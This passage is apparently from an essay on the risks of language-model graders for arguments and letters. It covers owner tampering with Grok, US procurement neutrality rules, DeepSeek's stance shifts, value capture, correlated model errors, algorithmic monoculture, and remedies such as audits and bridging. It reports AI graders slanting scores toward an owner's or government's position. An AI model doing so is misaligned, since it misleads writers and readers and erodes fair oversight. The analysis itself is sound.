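People noticed the Grok case because they could read what Grok wrote. A line in a grading prompt that asked for stronger evidence from the owner's critics would be much harder to notice, because the only sign would be slightly lower scores. The Grok case makes this kind of tampering plausible, but there is no documented example of it in a grader.

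### Pressure from governments

The United States has openly set political conditions on the models its government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A White House budget office memo by Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply it. The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

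Every new contract for a language model must include requirements on both principles. Agencies may also ask for details of the model's system prompt, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the principles for its own purchasing.

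Some of this would help to prevent capture. The memo's example of a bias test, which uses pairs of prompts on political topics, resembles a stance-swap test, and the question about other governments could reveal foreign pressure. The main worry is that the government decides what counts as neutral. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, proposed contract terms that let the government test models for bias without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A later draft kept the principles and still let the government use its own benchmarks. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that such undefined standards could push developers to adjust their models to an administration's politics.

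The final terms took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, they drop most of the disputed wording and ask for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. The terms also override conflicting company policies, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

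These documents show a government trying to influence the politics of models, but they don't show that any model's answers changed, let alone its scores for arguments. The rules cover only what federal agencies buy, but a developer might change the version it sells to everyone because maintaining two versions costs more.

We have evidence of how China's DeepSeek Reasoner behaves, but not of why. Germani and Spitale report that it gave 50% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when they named no author, and 0% when they told it that it was the author. It explained that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. Its written reasoning showed a tension between judging the quality of arguments and keeping to the Chinese government's position. A grader that resolved this tension in the government's favour would be captured, whether officials had demanded that behaviour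 or the model had learned it from its training data.

### Scores that change writers and later models

A grader's scores could displace a writer's own aims even if they didn't favor its makers' views. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes this kind of effect in *Value Capture*. A person or group with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their circumstances. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on holiday who skipped the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

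Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *U.S. News & World Report*. Before the ranking, applicants compared schools with different missions and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, according to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, most aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. The schools changed too, but Nguyen points out that administrators may only have been responding to incentives, whereas the students seemed to care about the ranking itself.

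People can use a metric without value capture. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop counting if they don't. Nguyen also describes a subtler case in which people still state their old values but judge their success by the metric. The mother who wrote about her son's accident might still say that she wants safer streets. But she would be judging her letter by its score if she cut the story because it lowered her sufficiency score and counted the letter a success because it got a 3.

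Nguyen argues that institutions need metrics that are stable and easy to apply at scale, and that such metrics tend to leave out whatever is subtle or local. A national rubric for arguments would have the same problem. There is good evidence that value capture happens with other metrics, but extending this to argument scores is conjecture.

The scores could also affect later models. If writers adapt to a grader and newspapers publish the letters it scores highly, developers who train on published text will teach new models the same style and opinions. A developer could also use the grader's scores directly as rewards in training. Errors could spread in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked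 a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

That is one documented step, but no published study seems to have followed the whole loop, from a model's scores to people's writing to the next model's scores.

### How a small slant grows at the top

Suppose a language model grades 500 letters in favour of a lower speed limit and 500 against it, and both sides argue equally well. The scores on each side follow a bell curve, but the model raises the scores of letters in favour by 0.2 standard deviations. This bias is hard to notice in individual letters, because a random letter in favour would outscore a random letter against only 56% of the time.

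Suppose the newspaper publishes the top 1%. If the letters against have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 2.44. About 1.26% of the letters in favour score above it, compared with 0.74% of the letters against. The favoured side's share of the published letters is therefore

1.26 / (1.26 + 0.74) = 0.63

The imbalance is smaller when the newspaper publishes more letters.

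| Letters published, out of 1,000 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 270 | 230 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

Readers who saw ten letters a day would conclude that one side had nearly twice as many good arguments. Real scores won't follow a bell curve exactly, and on a three-point scale many letters would tie for the top mark. But whenever scores become rarer towards the top, a small shift in scores has its largest relative effect on the few texts that most people read.

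### Ten outlets with one grader

Now suppose that a grader wrongly rejects a sound argument with probability 0.2, and that the writer sends the argument to ten outlets. If each outlet has its own grader and the graders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten outlets use the same grader with the same rubric, and it gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 0.2, or one in five. The average number of wrongful rejections is two out of ten either way. With one shared grader, however, a fifth of these writers have nowhere to publish.

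The first figure is so low mainly because it assumes the graders err independently. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases all the graders share the same blind spots and give the same verdict, and that in the rest they are independent. The chance that all ten reject the argument is then about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in fifty, nearly 200,000 times the fully independent figure. If the models' errors overlapped even slightly, using ten different models would therefore protect writers much less than the first calculation suggests.

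Different language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

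Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms. Each firm picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of this gap is fair, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. Twenty perfect graders would all choose the same quarter and leave the other 75% without interviews. The figures therefore measure how similar the models' rankings are, but not how many good applicants the models wrongly shut out.

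### When a better grader makes everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on a shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its list. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

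The same thing can happen with two newspapers that don't want to print the same letter. Suppose there are three letters, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either newspaper. Each editor independently ranks them correctly half the time and randomly otherwise. A shared grader ranks them correctly 53% of the time and randomly otherwise. The table shows the expected value of the letter a newspaper gets.

| | The other newspaper uses its editor | The other newspaper uses the grader |
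|---|---|---|
| Uses its own editor | 1.271 | 1.262 |
| Uses the shared grader | 1.295 | 1.265 |

Each newspaper does better with the grader, whatever the other one does, but once both have switched, each gets 1.265 instead of the 1.271 it had before. The second newspaper to choose could spot a good letter that the first overlooked when they had separate editors, but with a shared grader it takes the next letter on the same list, which contains the same mistakes.

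The loss here is under 1%, and a much more accurate grader would leave both newspapers better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But these models measure the average quality of what gets chosen, which could stay high even if the same people lost out every time.

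### Are models worse than editors?

Editors, teachers and moderators also impose standards, often without writing them down, so a newspaper that switched to a grader would be replacing one set of preferences with another. There is still the worry that everyone would use the same grader. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants. Discrimination varied greatly between employers, so an applicant could do better elsewhere. Bone and colleagues argue that hiring with language models could replace this variety with the same biases across the whole market.

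Defenders can also point out that a model is far cheaper to audit than an editor. This is probably the strongest reply, but it holds only if outsiders can run the audits and the company has to act on the results.

Competition between graders offers only partial protection. It should work reasonably well against deliberate tampering, since rivals and journalists have good reason to expose it. It works less well against slants that rivals share, because customers who switch get the same slant from the next supplier. Most readers also can't tell a fair grader from a slanted one, so they may choose one that agrees with them. Competition could then give each political camp its own grader, which would prevent any one company from dominating debate but leave people without a common standard.

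### Publishing rubrics and comparing them

Publishing the rubric lets people challenge it and check whether an outlet applies it consistently. xAI began posting Grok's system prompts publicly after the May 2025 incident. But a published prompt can't reveal a slant the model picked up in training, and outsiders have to trust that it is the prompt in use. Publishing the rubric also helps people tailor their arguments to score well. Forethought thinks its proposed tools would probably need auditable methods to earn trust, but it also suggests varying the tests of AI models so that the tests are harder to game. An outlet could similarly publish its criteria and vary their exact wording between runs.

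Showing scores from several rubrics side by side would let readers see how an argument's rank depends on what they value. For example, a letter might come third under a rubric based on cogency and ninetieth under one that also rewarded testimony. However, a slant in the model itself would still affect the scores under every rubric.

People may also ignore the detail. Nguyen cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The UN published the ranking with a long report on its limitations, but governments largely ignored the report and competed to move up the list. Similarly, if an outlet showed three scores, readers might average them.

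### Audits by outsiders

Stance-swap audits address slant most directly. Companies already run similar tests on themselves, and Hickok (2026) criticises the White House memo for letting vendors do their own evaluations. An outside auditor would need access to the exact model and prompt in use, and would need to retest them after each change. GSA's terms require a contractor to report within seven days any material change that increases bias, but this relies on the contractor noticing the increase.

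An audit also has to be large enough. Suppose the differences between paired scores have the same standard deviation as the scores themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the auditor would need about

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 196

pairs. For 20 issues, that comes to nearly 4,000 pairs. The issues should include some in which the model's owner has a stake, such as the regulation of AI companies.

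### Approval across camps

A bridging rule promotes something only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. The best-known example is the algorithm behind X's Community Notes. Volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline, iᵤ is how generous the rater is and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to people in general. In the last term, which captures taste, fᵤ places the rater on a scale that often roughly matches left versus right, and fₙ places the note on the same scale. This term raises the predicted rating when fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The algorithm works out all these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. It displays notes whose iₙ is high enough.

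Suppose that 80 raters are on the left (f = 1) and 20 are on the right (f = −1), and that all are equally generous. Everyone on the left rates note A as helpful and everyone on the right rates it as unhelpful, so its average is 0.8. Note B averages 0.7 on both sides. A simple average would favour note A. To reproduce note A's ratings, the algorithm needs μ + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and μ + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so fₙ is 0.5 and μ + iₙ is also 0.5. For note B, fₙ is 0 and μ + iₙ is 0.7. Note B therefore has the higher iₙ, even though most of the raters preferred note A. (The real algorithm also includes a penalty that pulls the numbers towards zero, which makes it more cautious when a note has few ratings.)

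Bridging protects against control by a majority of raters, and by a model's owner as long as people supply the ratings. Forethought suggests having models predict which notes would pass, so that those notes can appear sooner, and checking the predictions against readers' actual reactions. A model would then again determine which notes appear, at least for the first few hours.

However, bridging is a poor rule for choosing arguments. People mark down arguments for conclusions they reject, so a cogent case for one side may never win approval from the other, while a bland letter might pass easily. A true claim that one camp refuses to accept would also fail. Bridging would work better for approving the rubric, the pairs used in an audit or the explanation printed beside a score, since people who disagree about speed limits can still agree that a rule is fair.

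### Uncertainty, appeals and limits on use

A grader could report a range instead of a single score, based on repeated runs, different wordings and different models. An editor would then know which letters were too close to rank and could choose among them at random. In the earlier example, drawing ten letters at random from the top 100, instead of taking the top ten, would reduce the favoured side's share from 63% to 59%, but some of the published letters would be slightly worse. The range wouldn't reflect any slant that all the runs, wordings and models shared, so a narrow range could make a biased score look more trustworthy than it is.

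Appeals help people the grader has misjudged, as long as a person reads the argument afresh and can overturn the score. But they correct only the mistakes that people contest. In the earlier example, a newspaper hid 1,620 sound comments a month. If one in ten of those writers appealed and every appeal succeeded, 1,458 comments would stay hidden. Confident and experienced writers would probably appeal most, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Writers whose letters merely ranked low might never learn they had anything to appeal. An outlet could still learn from the pattern of successful appeals, especially if most came from one side.

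The most effective safeguard against entrenchment is to avoid using the scores for ranking. A newspaper could still use them to give writers private feedback, and researchers could still use them to compare groups. A slanted grader would then not directly affect which letters people read, and its scores could not lead ten outlets to shut out the same writer. Private feedback could still make people's writing more alike, and value capture would remain possible. Outlets would also need another way to order letters, such as an editor's taste, the time of posting or the number of clicks, and each of these has its own faults. The case for giving up ranking by score is therefore strongest where many outlets would share one grader, and weaker for a single newspaper whose readers can easily go elsewhere.
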